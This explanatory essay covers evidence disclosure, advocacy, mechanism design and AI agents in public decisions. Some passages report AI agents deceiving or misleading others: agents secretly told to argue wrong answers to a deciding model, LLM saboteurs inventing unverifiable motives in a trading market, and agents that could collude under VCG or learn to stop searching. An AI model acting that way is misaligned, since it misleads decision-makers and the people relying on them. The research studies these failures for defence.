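Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied parties who can hide evidence but cannot forge it. They questioned the common belief that competition between such parties always brings out everything relevant, arguing that it is sometimes not enough and sometimes unnecessary.

Suppose only the developer's agent has a flood survey, which puts the damage downstream at a whole number from 1 to 9, each equally likely beforehand. The developer wants the committee to believe the number is low. A trusting committee that sees no survey assumes the average, 5, so the agent shows any result up to 5 and hides anything worse. A more sceptical committee realises that the hidden results run from 6 to 9 and average 7.5. But then an agent with a 6 or a 7 would do better to show it. That leaves 8 and 9, which average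 8.5, so an agent with an 8 should show it too. Only a 9 is left, so the committee can treat silence as proof of a 9 and learns the survey's result in every case, even though its only source is biased.

To reason like this, the committee must know that a survey exists and that the developer prefers low numbers. If the developer might have no survey, silence is harder to interpret. A committee that lacks this knowledge can sometimes rely on competition instead. This requires that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known, a condition that Milgrom and Roberts identified and Gentzkow and Kamenica restate. If the downstream residents have an agent with the same survey, that agent will show the high numbers and the developer's agent will show the low ones, so even a gullible committee gets the facts.

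In the river example, the residents have no agent, and the other three parties all prefer plan B to plan C, so none of them wants the committee to focus on floods. Three competing advocates are therefore no better than one at drawing the committee's attention to floods.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition also reduces the need for scepticism when the decision-maker wants to advance the parties' own welfare. If the committee is about to choose something that is worse for the parties than an alternative, one of them has a reason to speak up. But the result concerns only the welfare of the parties who take part. A committee that cares about outsiders has to ask about them itself, for example by refusing to consider any riverside application without a flood survey.

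All of this assumes that evidence is hard to fake. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) models parties who can misrepresent evidence in their own favour, but only at a cost. If faking is easy, two opposed parties may just give the committee conflicting stories. AI agents could make written reports and photographs much easier to fake, but they could also help to check them, and it isn't obvious which effect will be larger.

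### Why one investigator may stop halfway

So far the parties have already had their evidence, but somebody usually has to find it. In 1999 the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explained why two advocates might do this better than a neutral official. Tirole (1993) had set out a small version of their model in a lecture, *The Internal Organization of Government*.

A government can adopt policy A, adopt policy B or keep the status quo. It adopts a policy if it sees evidence only for that one, and keeps the status quo if it sees evidence for both or neither. Searching for evidence on one side costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*. The government cannot easily reward people for the quality of their evidence, so it bases their pay on the decision.

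Suppose a search costs £12,000 and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A single investigator earns £50,000 if the government adopts either policy A or policy B, and nothing if it keeps the status quo. Searching only for evidence in favour of A brings an expected £30,000, or £18,000 after costs. If the investigator searches for evidence for both policies, the government acts only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The expected reward then falls to £24,000, which only covers the cost of the two searches, so the investigator makes just one.

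A larger reward would not help, because the second search makes the reward less likely. In general, if the probability of action is *x* after one search, it is 2*x*(1 − *x*) after two, which is no higher once *x* is a half or more. The government also cannot pay for the status quo as well as for action, because the investigator could then collect the money by doing nothing.

Suppose one advocate works for A and another for B, and each earns £50,000 only if its side wins. Each wins when its own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24 per cent of the time, so the expected reward is £12,000 and just covers the cost of searching. The government gets both searches. An advocate does not mind finding evidence that cancels out the other side's, because it would otherwise have lost.

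The argument depends on how people are paid. If the government could pay £20,000 for each piece of evidence, whatever it then decided, a single investigator would be willing to do both searches. Tirole admits to overstating the case for rewards based on decisions, since colleagues often remember whether an official argued well. For AI investigators, the argument depends on how developers train them. The case for advocates is weaker if an agent will search both sides when instructed, without a fee. But if training rewarded reports that led to action, the agent could learn to stop after the first search, as the paid investigator does. Making searches free would not solve this, because the second search would still lower the chance of action from 60 to 48 per cent.

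Advocates also hide evidence that hurts their own side. An environment ministry looking for evidence in its favour may discover that pollution is expensive to curb, and it has no reason to publish that. Tirole expects this to favour the status quo too much, because when one side conceals a damaging fact and the other side finds nothing, the government sees no reason to act. A single investigator who can hide evidence errs the other way, toward too much change. An investigator who finds evidence for both policies will suppress the evidence for one of them to show that the work produced a result.

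### Evidence that is useful only together

Two advocates can both give up on gathering evidence if each one's findings are worth little without the other's. Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition*, imagines a legislature that will abandon the status quo only if two pieces of evidence point to the same new policy. Suppose a council will replace an old flood wall only if a river study and a soil study both support the same new design. The advocate for one design is responsible for the river study, and the advocate for the other is responsible for the soil study. Neither can win with one study alone, and each knows that the other has no reason to supply the second, so neither does their study. A single neutral engineer might well have done both.

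Adding more advocates on the same side can cause a similar failure. Stephenson points out that people are also tempted to let others pay for research. So if each of 10,000 residents had an agent, the committee could receive 10,000 short complaints without any agent having paid for a flood survey. One well-funded agent representing all the residents would probably be more useful to the committee.

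Davidoff's rival plans are closer to what Stephenson calls a tournament, in which competitors each design a solution and the winner gets a reward. Nobody has to list the options beforehand, so somebody may think of the wetland. Because a slightly better plan can win the whole prize, competitors have a reason to work hard, but also to distort information or sabotage one another. Much of the work on the losing plans is also wasted, though AI agents should reduce this waste more than they reduce the distortion.

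### Who has to prove what

A decision-maker could also investigate alone, as judges do to a greater extent in inquisitorial legal systems. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared the two approaches by assuming that the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties, which seems to disadvantage advocates. Hearing the parties was still strictly better, because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on one of them and so learn something even when neither has produced conclusive evidence.

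A calculation much simpler than Shin's model shows how this can work. In it, a project is equally likely to be safe or harmful. The developer's agent knows which it is in 90 per cent of cases, and the residents' agent in 20 per cent. Each can prove what it knows but will do so only if that helps its own side. An arbitrator who investigates alone finds out in 55 per cent of cases, the average of the two, and guesses in the rest. Half of those guesses are wrong, so 22.5 per cent of all decisions are mistakes.

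If the arbitrator hears the parties and rejects the project unless the developer proves it safe, the only mistakes occur when the project is safe but the developer doesn't know it, which is 5 per cent of all cases. If the arbitrator instead approves every project that the residents cannot prove harmful, 40 per cent of decisions are mistakes, so a hearing that puts the burden of proof on the wrong side is much worse than no hearing. In this small example, hearing the parties also has no advantage if both sides are equally likely to know the truth.

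In many planning and environmental disputes, the developer seems to be much better informed than the residents, because it has the drawings and the engineers. Requiring the residents to prove harm is a bad rule in such cases, even if an excellent agent represents them. But an arbitrator has to know roughly which side is better informed, and powerful parties will argue about that too.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, found that neither adversarial nor inquisitorial procedure is always better. In their model, the adversarial decision uses only the most favourable evidence from each side, while the neutral investigator averages the whole sample. If five studies estimate flood damage at 2, 3, 3, 4 and 13, the average is 5. The advocates would present the 2 and the 13, and a judge who split the difference would settle on 7.5. An agent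 that can commission a hundred studies will also tend to find a more extreme one than an opponent with money for three, so the committee should ask how many studies each side ran. However, the parties often know things that an outside investigator does not.

### What advocacy planning and negotiated rules achieved

People who tried Davidoff's idea soon ran into problems that these models all leave out. Lisa Peattie, an anthropologist at MIT, worked with Urban Planning Aid, a group of advocate planners in the Boston area. In a 1968 essay she argued that a poor neighbourhood differs from a defendant as a client, because its residents want different things and many belong to no organisation. The planners therefore end up choosing whom to speak for and which issues to raise. A cheap AI planner would still need someone to tell it what the neighbourhood wants.

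The political scientist Frances Fox Piven made a harsher criticism in 1970. She thought that poor people had gained influence mainly by causing trouble, through protests and rent strikes. In her view, advocate planners drew them into long technical meetings, the kind of politics they were least equipped for, and officials could let the meetings run on without conceding anything. Supporters of the approach can point to the renewal scheme that Davidoff mentioned, where a counter-plan apparently saved homes. Both could be right, since a plan probably helps most when officials already have a reason to give way, and a good submission from an AI agent does not by itself give them one.

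American regulators tested nearly the opposite idea, that less argument and more bargaining would improve public decisions. As the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* explains, a 1946 law generally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule, let the public comment and then publish the final version. Firms and campaigners often treat the comments as preparation for a lawsuit. Under the alternative, negotiated rulemaking, the agency first brings representatives of the affected interests together to agree on the text of the proposal. *Reg Neg Redux* (2014) traces this method to a 1979 essay by Peter Schuck about the faults of the overly adversarial standard process. Congress endorsed negotiated rulemaking in 1990 and made its authorisation permanent in 1996.

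Supporters of negotiated rulemaking promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. Coglianese (1997) checked both promises in *Assessing Consensus*. Opponents had challenged 6 of the 12 negotiated rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had adopted, a higher rate than for the agency's rules overall. Negotiation also saved little time, since the negotiated rules took nearly three years on average, about as long as ordinary ones. Coglianese suggested that formal negotiation can create new disputes, such as who deserves a seat or whether the final rule matches what the parties agreed.

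Twelve rules is a small sample, and the EPA did not choose them at random, so the comparison could be biased in either direction. It is unfair to negotiation if the agency picked disputes that looked unusually bitter, and too favorable if it picked ones that looked easy to settle. Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped develop the procedure, also disputed the counting. He argued that some of the delays and lawsuits had little to do with the negotiations and that some of the challenges were minor. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, Coglianese (2001) replied that the evidence did not support these criticisms and that the original promises remained unfulfilled.

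The parties reached agreement fairly often. Kerwin and Langbein (1995) studied eight EPA negotiations, on subjects including smoke from new wood-burning stoves, and seven concluded successfully. In later work they compared negotiated rules with conventional ones and found that participants thought better of the negotiated process. This is some evidence in its favor, but participants are the people most likely to approve of a deal they made themselves. Neither their satisfaction nor the number of lawsuits shows whether a rule made the air cleaner at a reasonable cost. The record is therefore decent evidence against the claim that bargaining saves time and reduces litigation, but weak evidence about which procedure serves the public better.

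### AI debaters before a less informed judge

Experiments with AI can test more directly whether a judge who knows less than the advocates reaches the right answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed in 2018 that people might supervise very capable AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human. They hoped defending a lie would be harder than exposing one.

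*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate using questions about long stories. Two AI debaters who had read the story were each assigned a different answer to defend before a judge who had not. The judge could see which of their quotations came from the text. Human judges chose the correct answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had neither the story nor a debate. AI judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate.

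This setup is close to the best case in the economic models, because one side always wants the truth known, the quotations can be verified, and the judge has no other access to the story. Google DeepMind researchers tested a wider range of questions in 2024 and got more mixed results. Debate beat a single adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not reliably beat a judge working alone. So advocates should be most useful to a planning committee on facts that it cannot easily look up.

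*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 paper by Rahman and colleagues, tested how well people judged factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many already had firm opinions. They were more accurate after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after hearing from only one. The benefit was greater for people with mainstream views than for sceptics, so prior beliefs still had an effect. The claims had correct answers, unlike a choice between a larger building and a quieter street.

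### A crowd of advocates and one deciding model

These debates gave each side one advocate and a turn to speak. A real committee may receive many submissions from one side, and it may use an AI model to read them. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested how a deciding model is affected when some of its advisers are deliberately wrong. The model received a question, the possible answers and the opinions of five other agents, in random order. The researchers secretly told zero to five of those agents to argue for a particular wrong answer. The questions covered academic subjects, social stereotypes and the choice of software tools, and all had verifiable answers.

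Five honest advisers generally left the deciding model as accurate as before or slightly more so. Most models also coped with one or two dishonest advisers, but their accuracy collapsed once three of the five argued for the wrong answer. When all five did so, one model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, was right less than 10 per cent of the time. Better-informed models often held up well against a dishonest minority, but their accuracy then fell more steeply once it became a majority.

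The form of an argument mattered as well as the number of advisers making it. Ko and colleagues had a single dishonest adviser write either one sentence or up to three paragraphs arguing for the same wrong answer. Longer arguments lowered the accuracy of the smaller of two Qwen models by about 3 to 4 percentage points on the stereotype questions. The larger model lost about 10 points on the stereotype questions whose text plainly contained the answer. It was also more easily swayed by advisers who stressed their expertise or laid out a formal-looking argument, a style that did little extra damage to the smaller model. More capable advisers also did more damage, and in several tasks an adviser from the deciding model's own family misled it more than OpenAI's GPT-4o did.

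The models in these tests were small or are now well out of date, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models, but the researchers found a similar weakness in a model trained to reason at length before answering. The tests were also harsher than a proper hearing, since the advisers did not answer one another and nobody cross-examined them. Even so, the pattern is a serious warning for any office that uses a model to summarise public comments. If a developer sends a thousand separately worded letters in support of plan B, the model's summary may present one party's persistence as wide agreement.

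Some of this is easy to prevent. The office can require each submission to name the party it represents, merge submissions from the same source, limit their length and give each side one reply. It can also use a model from a different company than the advocates do. But giving each side equal space requires someone to list the sides, and people who never organise will be missing from the list unless an official thinks to add them.

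## The case for designed rules and neutral mediators

An office that merges duplicate letters and limits their length changes what an agent can gain by flooding it. Some economists and computer scientists would go much further. They expect advocate agents to keep pursuing their own parties' interests, and they look for rules under which doing so also serves everyone else. A rule is *incentive-compatible* if reporting one's true preferences is the best strategy under it. A *mediator* is a person, program or AI agent that represents no party and proposes, selects or enforces outcomes.

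### What agents do without rules

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in games where everybody gains if everybody cooperates, but each player is tempted to let the others cooperate instead. In its version of the best-known such game, the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0, so a player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. Across four such games, the models achieved only 7 per cent of the possible gain from cooperating. Only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated with any frequency.

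A mediator can improve on this without forcing anyone to cooperate. Suppose each player may delegate its move to a program whose instructions are public. The program cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. Two players who delegate get 2 points each. If one of them stays out and defects instead, the program defects too and both get 1, so neither has a reason to leave. In the experiment, the models proposed such mediators themselves and chose among them by approval voting, in which each voter can back several proposals. They achieved about 70 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 80 per cent under contracts that moved points between players depending on what they did.

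Neither arrangement guarantees cooperation, because a player who expects everyone else to refuse the mediator and defect has no reason to act differently. Cooperation between the players can also harm other people. When two shops cooperate by no longer undercutting each other, for example, their customers pay higher prices.

### Choosing an agent is also a game

Madmon and Tennenholtz argue in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that choosing which agent to use is itself a strategic game, because how well an agent does depends on the agent it faces. They want mediators to work at this stage too, before the agents interact.

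In one of their examples, two firms send agents to negotiate a contract. Each firm can use an expensive, high-quality model or a cheap one. Firm 2 can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices, which makes the negotiation more efficient but shifts bargaining power towards Firm 2. The table gives each pair of results after costs, with Firm 1's first.

| | Firm 1: expensive model | Firm 1: cheap model |
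|---|---|---|
| Firm 2: expensive model | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Firm 2: cheap model | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Firm 2: expensive model and tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Firm 2: cheap model and tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Firm 1 does better with the cheap model whatever Firm 2 does, and Firm 2 does better with the cheap model and the tool whatever Firm 1 does, so each firm ends up with 3.90. Both would do better if they used expensive models without the tool (3.91 and 4.23), but each firm would then gain by switching.

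If the platform that hosts the negotiation bans the tool, both firms choose the cheap model and get 4.62 and 3.85. Their total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest in the table. But Firm 2 gets 0.05 less than before, so the ban is not a Pareto improvement even for the two firms unless Firm 1 shares some of its gain. The platform would also need to know most of these figures to be sure that a ban helps.

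Madmon and Tennenholtz also describe gentler methods. Suppose two firms' agents can work together only if they use the same message format, but each firm prefers a different one. A mediator can pick a format and promise a large reward to any firm that uses it while the other does not. If the firms believe the promise, both do best by adopting that format, and the mediator never has to pay.

For a more realistic test, Madmon and Tennenholtz used average results from existing experiments in which pairs of language models bargained by alternating offers. Two people, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models. Without a mediator, the only stable pair is Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Alice and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for Bob. Restricting both to Google's Gemini models, apart from Gemini 1.5 Flash, would raise their combined result by 11.26 per cent. If a platform instead recommended a pair of models and gave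 out vouchers when both people followed the recommendation, the combined result would rise by 29.6 per cent. The vouchers would cost about a tenth of the original combined result.

These calculations show what Alice and Bob would choose if they knew all the averages, and nobody has run such a mediator with real users. The models are also long out of date. The restriction looks fragile, because if Gemini 1.5 Flash stays on the list, there is a second stable outcome, which is worse than having no restriction. A company that sells Gemini might favour the restriction for other reasons. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that some interventions do more harm than good, and suggest including outside firms in the model when a rule affects them. But their totals for the bargaining data count only Alice and Bob.

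### Charging each party for its effect on the others

In the river example, a mediator can learn what each plan is worth to each party only by asking the agents, who may lie. Between 1961 and 1973, the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a solution now called the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Every agent reports what each plan is worth to its party, and the plan with the highest total wins. Each party then pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. Party *i* pays *Wᵢ* − *Sᵢ*, where *Wᵢ* is the highest total the others could have had without it and *Sᵢ* is their total under the winning plan. When the parties bid for a single object, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

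If all four groups have agents that report honestly, plan C wins with a total of 12.

| | Best total for the others without this party | Others' total under plan C | Payment | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 8 (plan C) | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Neighbours | 9 (plan C) | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| City | 9 (plan C) | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Downstream residents | 15 (plan A) | 10 | 5 | −3 |

Only the downstream residents change the result. Without them, plan A would win and give the others 15 instead of 10, so the residents pay 5 and end up at −3. This is better than the −9 they would get under plan A, and it matches the best they could do by free bargaining without a right. But they would have 0 if nothing were built. VCG gives the empty land no special status, so the residents pay for blocking plan A just as a developer would pay for insisting on a taller tower.

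Their payment depends only on what the other agents report, so they gain nothing by claiming that plan A would cost them 90 instead of 9. If they exaggerated enough to prevent any building, they would pay 15. The developer cannot profit from lying either. To get plan A, it would have to claim to value the plan at more than 15, and it would then pay 11 for the harm to the others, leaving it with −2 instead of 4.

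Giving the residents their 5 back would let them exaggerate their loss without paying for it, although it would seem fairer. If their real loss from plan A were only 1, plan A would be the best plan, with a total of 14. The residents would still prefer plan C, and with a guaranteed refund they could get it by claiming a loss of 9. Sharing the 5 among the other three groups would instead give the developer a reason to exaggerate. If it claimed that plan A was worth 11 to it instead of 9, plan C would still win, but the residents' payment would rise to 7 and the developer would receive part of the increase.

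The money therefore has to go to someone outside the decision, such as the national treasury. The four groups then keep only 7 between them, less than the 10 they would have had from plan B with no payments. With thousands of participants this loss is usually small, because one person rarely changes the result. The government could also pay the residents a sum fixed in advance without giving anyone a reason to lie, but someone would have to decide that the residents deserve it and find the money.

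A more worrying weakness of VCG is that it makes honesty the best strategy only for agents that act alone. Suppose the developer and the city both claim that plan A is worth 25 to them. Plan A would now win even if either one dropped out, so neither pays anything. The developer gets 9 instead of 4, the city gets 4 instead of 3, and the people downstream get the worst flood. Krier's argument relies on agents that can find one another and form coalitions almost instantly, and such agents would be very good at colluding in this way.

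### When both sides can walk away

Residents would veto the project if they could, because they would then get 0 instead of −3. VCG works here only because they have to take part, whereas in ordinary trade both sides can refuse.

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) recount Vickrey's finding that no set of rules can make honesty always the best strategy, guarantee an efficient result, and do without an outside subsidy. Later economists avoided this conflict by requiring only that honesty be best when the others are honest too, but some people could then expect to lose by taking part. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if people may refuse to take part, the three aims cannot all be met even with this weaker form of honesty.

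Their theorem concerns one seller with an object and one buyer. Each knows their own value for the object, but only the range and likelihood of the other's possible values. If the two ranges overlap, no voluntary, unsubsidised mechanism can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the object more. VCG illustrates the difficulty. If the object is worth £40 to the seller and £60 to the buyer, the buyer pays £40 and the seller receives £60, so neither can gain by misstating their value. Somebody else has to supply the missing £20.

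Suppose that each value is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £100. Making every worthwhile trade happen would take an average subsidy of £16.67 per pair, which equals the average gain from those trades. Without a subsidy, even under the best possible mechanism, the buyer and seller trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least £25. A simple game in which both name a price at the same time, and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, achieves this. The seller does best to ask for £25 plus two thirds of their true value, and the buyer to offer £8.33 plus two thirds of theirs. If the seller's value is £40 and the buyer's is £60, the seller asks for £51.67, the buyer offers £48.33, and they lose a deal worth £20.

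About 44 per cent of worthwhile deals fail in this way, but these are the deals with the least to gain, so the traders still capture 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84 per cent. That loss seems tolerable when the item is a used snowboard. Myerson and Satterthwaite also found that the result is much worse if the pair can trade only through a broker who maximises profit.

| Arrangement | Smallest gap at which they trade | Share of possible gains achieved | Share kept by the two traders |
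|---|---|---|---|
| Best voluntary mechanism without subsidy | £25 | 84% | 84% |
| Profit-seeking broker | £50 | 50% | 25% |

The broker restricts trade to charge more for it. A platform that hosts everybody's agents could have the same incentive, so its neutrality matters at least as much as how well its rules are designed.

The theorem holds however skilfully the parties haggle. For any bargaining game, however long, one could build an adviser that asks a party for its true value and then bluffs exactly as the party would have. If the party was already playing its best strategy, it can't gain by lying to the adviser, because a lie would only make the adviser bluff differently. A proof about honest reporting to a mediator therefore also covers every kind of haggling in which the parties play their best strategies.

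The theorem has exceptions. If both sides know that the buyer values the object more, a fixed price can work. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped the assumption that people's value for the object is independent of how much money they have. They found that fully efficient trade is then possible if private information does not affect people's preferences too strongly. According to their survey of earlier work, trade also approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, because one trader's bluff then has little effect on the price.

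### When everybody has a veto

Adding more people has the opposite effect when everyone must agree on a single project. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies this kind of yes-or-no decision when each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose. Under mild conditions, the probability that they agree on a worthwhile project tends to zero as the group grows.

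Suppose a project would cost each of 10,000 residents between £0 and £100, with every amount equally likely, and would earn the developer £700,000. The residents' true losses would total about £500,000, so the project is almost certainly worthwhile. But one resident's claim hardly affects whether it goes ahead, so everybody can safely ask for nearly £100. The claims then approach £1 million and the developer gives up. Mailath and Postlewaite constructed an example in which everyone knows that the project is worthwhile, yet the chance of agreement tends to zero as the number of people grows.

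This is a serious problem for Krier's homeowners' club, and a reason for governments to have powers such as taxation and compulsory purchase, which let a project go ahead without everyone's consent. But removing the veto to stop 10,000 residents from demanding £100 each would also remove the protection it gave the people downstream, whom a mechanism could then leave at −3.

Better AI removes some obstacles to good rules. Agents could question 10,000 households in an afternoon and compare far more site plans than a committee has time to read. But they do not remove these two limits, because the proofs already assume that communication takes no time or effort and that nobody makes mistakes. The limits arise because people have reasons to hide some of what they know about themselves, and a more skilful agent hides it better. People sometimes tell the truth even when lying would benefit them,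 so they may do better than the theorems predict. An agent that strictly follows its client's interests could lose that advantage.

AI might also let negotiations use information that the parties would otherwise keep private. A trusted mediator could read a firm's accounts, report only whether a deal is worthwhile, and delete everything else. This could work for costs that appear in records, but no record shows how much a family dislikes noise, so the mediator would still depend on what the family's agent says.

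### Whether language models follow the incentives

An incentive-compatible rule helps only if agents respond to its incentives. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested this with five agents on each side of a market, such as job seekers and companies. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each knew everyone's preferences. In some markets they negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds, and in others the job seekers submitted rankings to a matching mechanism. The researchers ran each set-up 100 times.

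Shahidi and colleagues think agents could make deferred acceptance, a ranking procedure, practical. In every set-up, it produced stable matches (ones that no two participants would abandon for each other) in at least 86 per cent of trials. When the researchers paired agents at random for each round of free negotiation, the best set-up reached only 60 per cent. Agents that could choose whom to approach did better, and in a few markets nearly all of their matches were stable. Deferred acceptance still mostly outperformed these agents, which are the fairer comparison.

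Under deferred acceptance, a job seeker cannot gain by submitting a false ranking. In the two markets that Hoshino and colleagues could compare with an earlier experiment on people, the models were truthful 95 per cent of the time under this rule, compared with about 55 per cent for the people. Under a modified version in which a false ranking can help, the models were truthful less often (87 per cent) and the people more often (about 70 per cent). The models therefore seem to have followed the formal incentives more closely than the people did.

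The agents' behaviour did not always match their incentives. Honesty is also the best strategy under top trading cycles, a mechanism in which participants swap priorities in closed loops, but Gemini's agents were usually truthful only 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The rules may have been too complicated. GPT-5.2's agents were less truthful when the researchers described the same problem as a job market rather than a choice of school or nursery.

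The Boston mechanism, formerly used to assign pupils to schools in that city, makes each acceptance final immediately, so a pupil rejected by a popular first choice may find their second choice already full. Pupils can therefore gain by lying about their preferences. The models lied often and usually gained by it, sometimes leaving honest agents worse off. A badly designed rule has some protection because people find such lies hard to work out, but that protection may disappear when everyone's agent can find them.

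Small models follow incentives less reliably. Albayaydh and Zhao ran an auction in which three agents valued an object at 40, 65 and 90, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. Both of the models they tested gave the object to the right bidder in all 30 trials. The winner always bid exactly 90 with Llama 4 Scout, but only once with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. These errors didn't change who won because the next bidder valued the object at only 65. A bid of 75 would have lost to a rival who valued the object at 80, so picking the right winner when the top two values are far apart is weak evidence that the rule is working.

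Albayaydh and Zhao also had pairs of agents divide 100 units each of two goods, where each agent valued a different good twice as highly as the other. The best trade gives each agent all of its preferred good, and an even split of both goods achieves 75 per cent of the value of that trade. In free conversation, the agents agreed in 93 to 97 per cent of trials. With a fixed format for offers and acceptances, they always agreed, but their deals achieved only 76 to 84 per cent of the possible value. In a harder task, three agents agreed on how to share out five jobs in only 1 of 24 attempts, though faults in the set-up may explain much of that failure.

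### Mediators chosen by vote

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) used a larger simulation to test whether agents would keep using a mediator they could ignore. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods and had to trade for the other two. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 saboteurs that always cheated.

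The agents proposed designs for a mediator and voted on them. When both sides handed a trade to the winning mediator, neither could cheat. Honest agents ended up with 29 per cent more utility than in a market where agents could only talk. A market with an outside regulator that fined and suspended cheats produced less total utility than the mediated market but divided it much more evenly, with a Gini coefficient of 0.068 compared with 0.221 (0 means perfect equality). Someone who cares most about the worst-off traders might reasonably prefer the regulator.

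A rule that works in a game with two moves can fail where using it takes effort. Contracts did best in CoopEval, but in this market honest agents did slightly worse with them than with no mechanism. Signing took several steps, many agents refused because of the penalty for breach, and the number of trades fell from 12,563 to 2,717.

Ng and Shen then gave the saboteurs a language model and improved their instructions over six versions. In the most damaging version, the saboteurs mentioned real trades and invented motives for them that honest agents could not check. This lowered honest agents' utility by 13.3 per cent. But the first version had raised it by 14 per cent, and the researchers ran each version only once, so chance could account for much of either figure. The market's survival is still encouraging, although a rule that withstands one model's attacks may fail against a newer model.

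In both CoopEval and this simulation, only the players proposed and voted on mediators. If the developer, the neighbours and the city chose a mediator for the river site in the same way, none of them would have a reason to choose one that took the flood into account. Using only those three parties' reports, VCG would select plan A and charge nobody for the flood. The developer would pay 2, because without the developer the neighbours and the city would have had plan B, which is worth 2 more to them.

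## The case that bargains between represented parties leave the public out

The people below the river site would be safer with an agent of their own and a say in choosing the mediator. Sceptics have to explain why anybody would go without an agent if agents cost almost nothing. One explanation is that many of the people affected cannot organise or cannot instruct anyone. Sceptics also argue that bargaining can fail even when everyone has an agent, because each party may gain by staying out of an agreement and thousands of individually acceptable deals can add up to prices and rules that nobody chose.

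### People who never get an agent

Mancur Olson, an American economist, explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to defend interests that all their members share. Suppose a tariff on sugar would earn ten producers an extra £10 million each and cost 50 million shoppers £3 each. The shoppers would lose £150 million in total, while the producers would gain £100 million. But any one producer could pay for a successful £1 million lobbying campaign alone and still gain £9 million. A shopper who gave up an evening to fight the tariff would be protecting £3, and would save the same £3 if other people defeated it. Olson concluded that large groups organise mainly when they can force people to contribute or can offer benefits that only members get, such as cheap insurance.

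The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had already described the result in *The Semisovereign People* (1960). He thought about 90 per cent of Americans could not get into the pressure-group system, so he doubted some colleagues' hope that competing groups would balance one another. He wrote that "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent". He also argued that the outcome of a conflict depends on how many people join it, so the stronger side tries to settle things privately while the weaker side appeals to the public. Fast agents could help the stronger side, because three of them might agree on plan B in a few seconds, before any councillor or local newspaper knew there was something to object to.

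Krier replies that the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition just as quickly. This is partly convincing, because an agent could notice the sugar tariff and send an objection for a few pence, making even a £3 stake worth defending. The producers would gain less from cheap agents, since they could already afford lobbyists.

However, it is easier to get people to send an objection than to get them to pay. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, point out that in a truly voluntary bargain, people first decide whether to take part, and then only those who join bargain. In their model, the outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even tiny transaction costs can rule out the efficient one.

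Suppose a flood wall costs £30,050 and is worth £100 to each of 1,000 households. If 400 households join the talks, they will build the wall and pay about £75 each. But any one of them could leave and get the wall for nothing, because the other 399 would still build it. This incentive to leave lasts until only 301 remain, the smallest number for whom the wall is worth its cost. Each then pays £99.83 for something worth £100. If taking part costs each household even 20 pence, counting computing and the value of its time, those 301 do better to stay away too. The wall then isn't built, although it would be worth £100,000 to the 1,000 households together.

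The ability to exclude people who did not pay doesn't always solve this problem. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) studied goods that a group can keep to itself, such as a club's swimming pool. They found that some people may profit by letting others build the pool and negotiating entry afterwards. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen later found that bargaining between two parties was always efficient in their model, but could be inefficient with three or more if taking part was voluntary. Cheap agents therefore remove a large part of the obstacle Olson described by making negotiation easier, but people can still gain by letting others pay.

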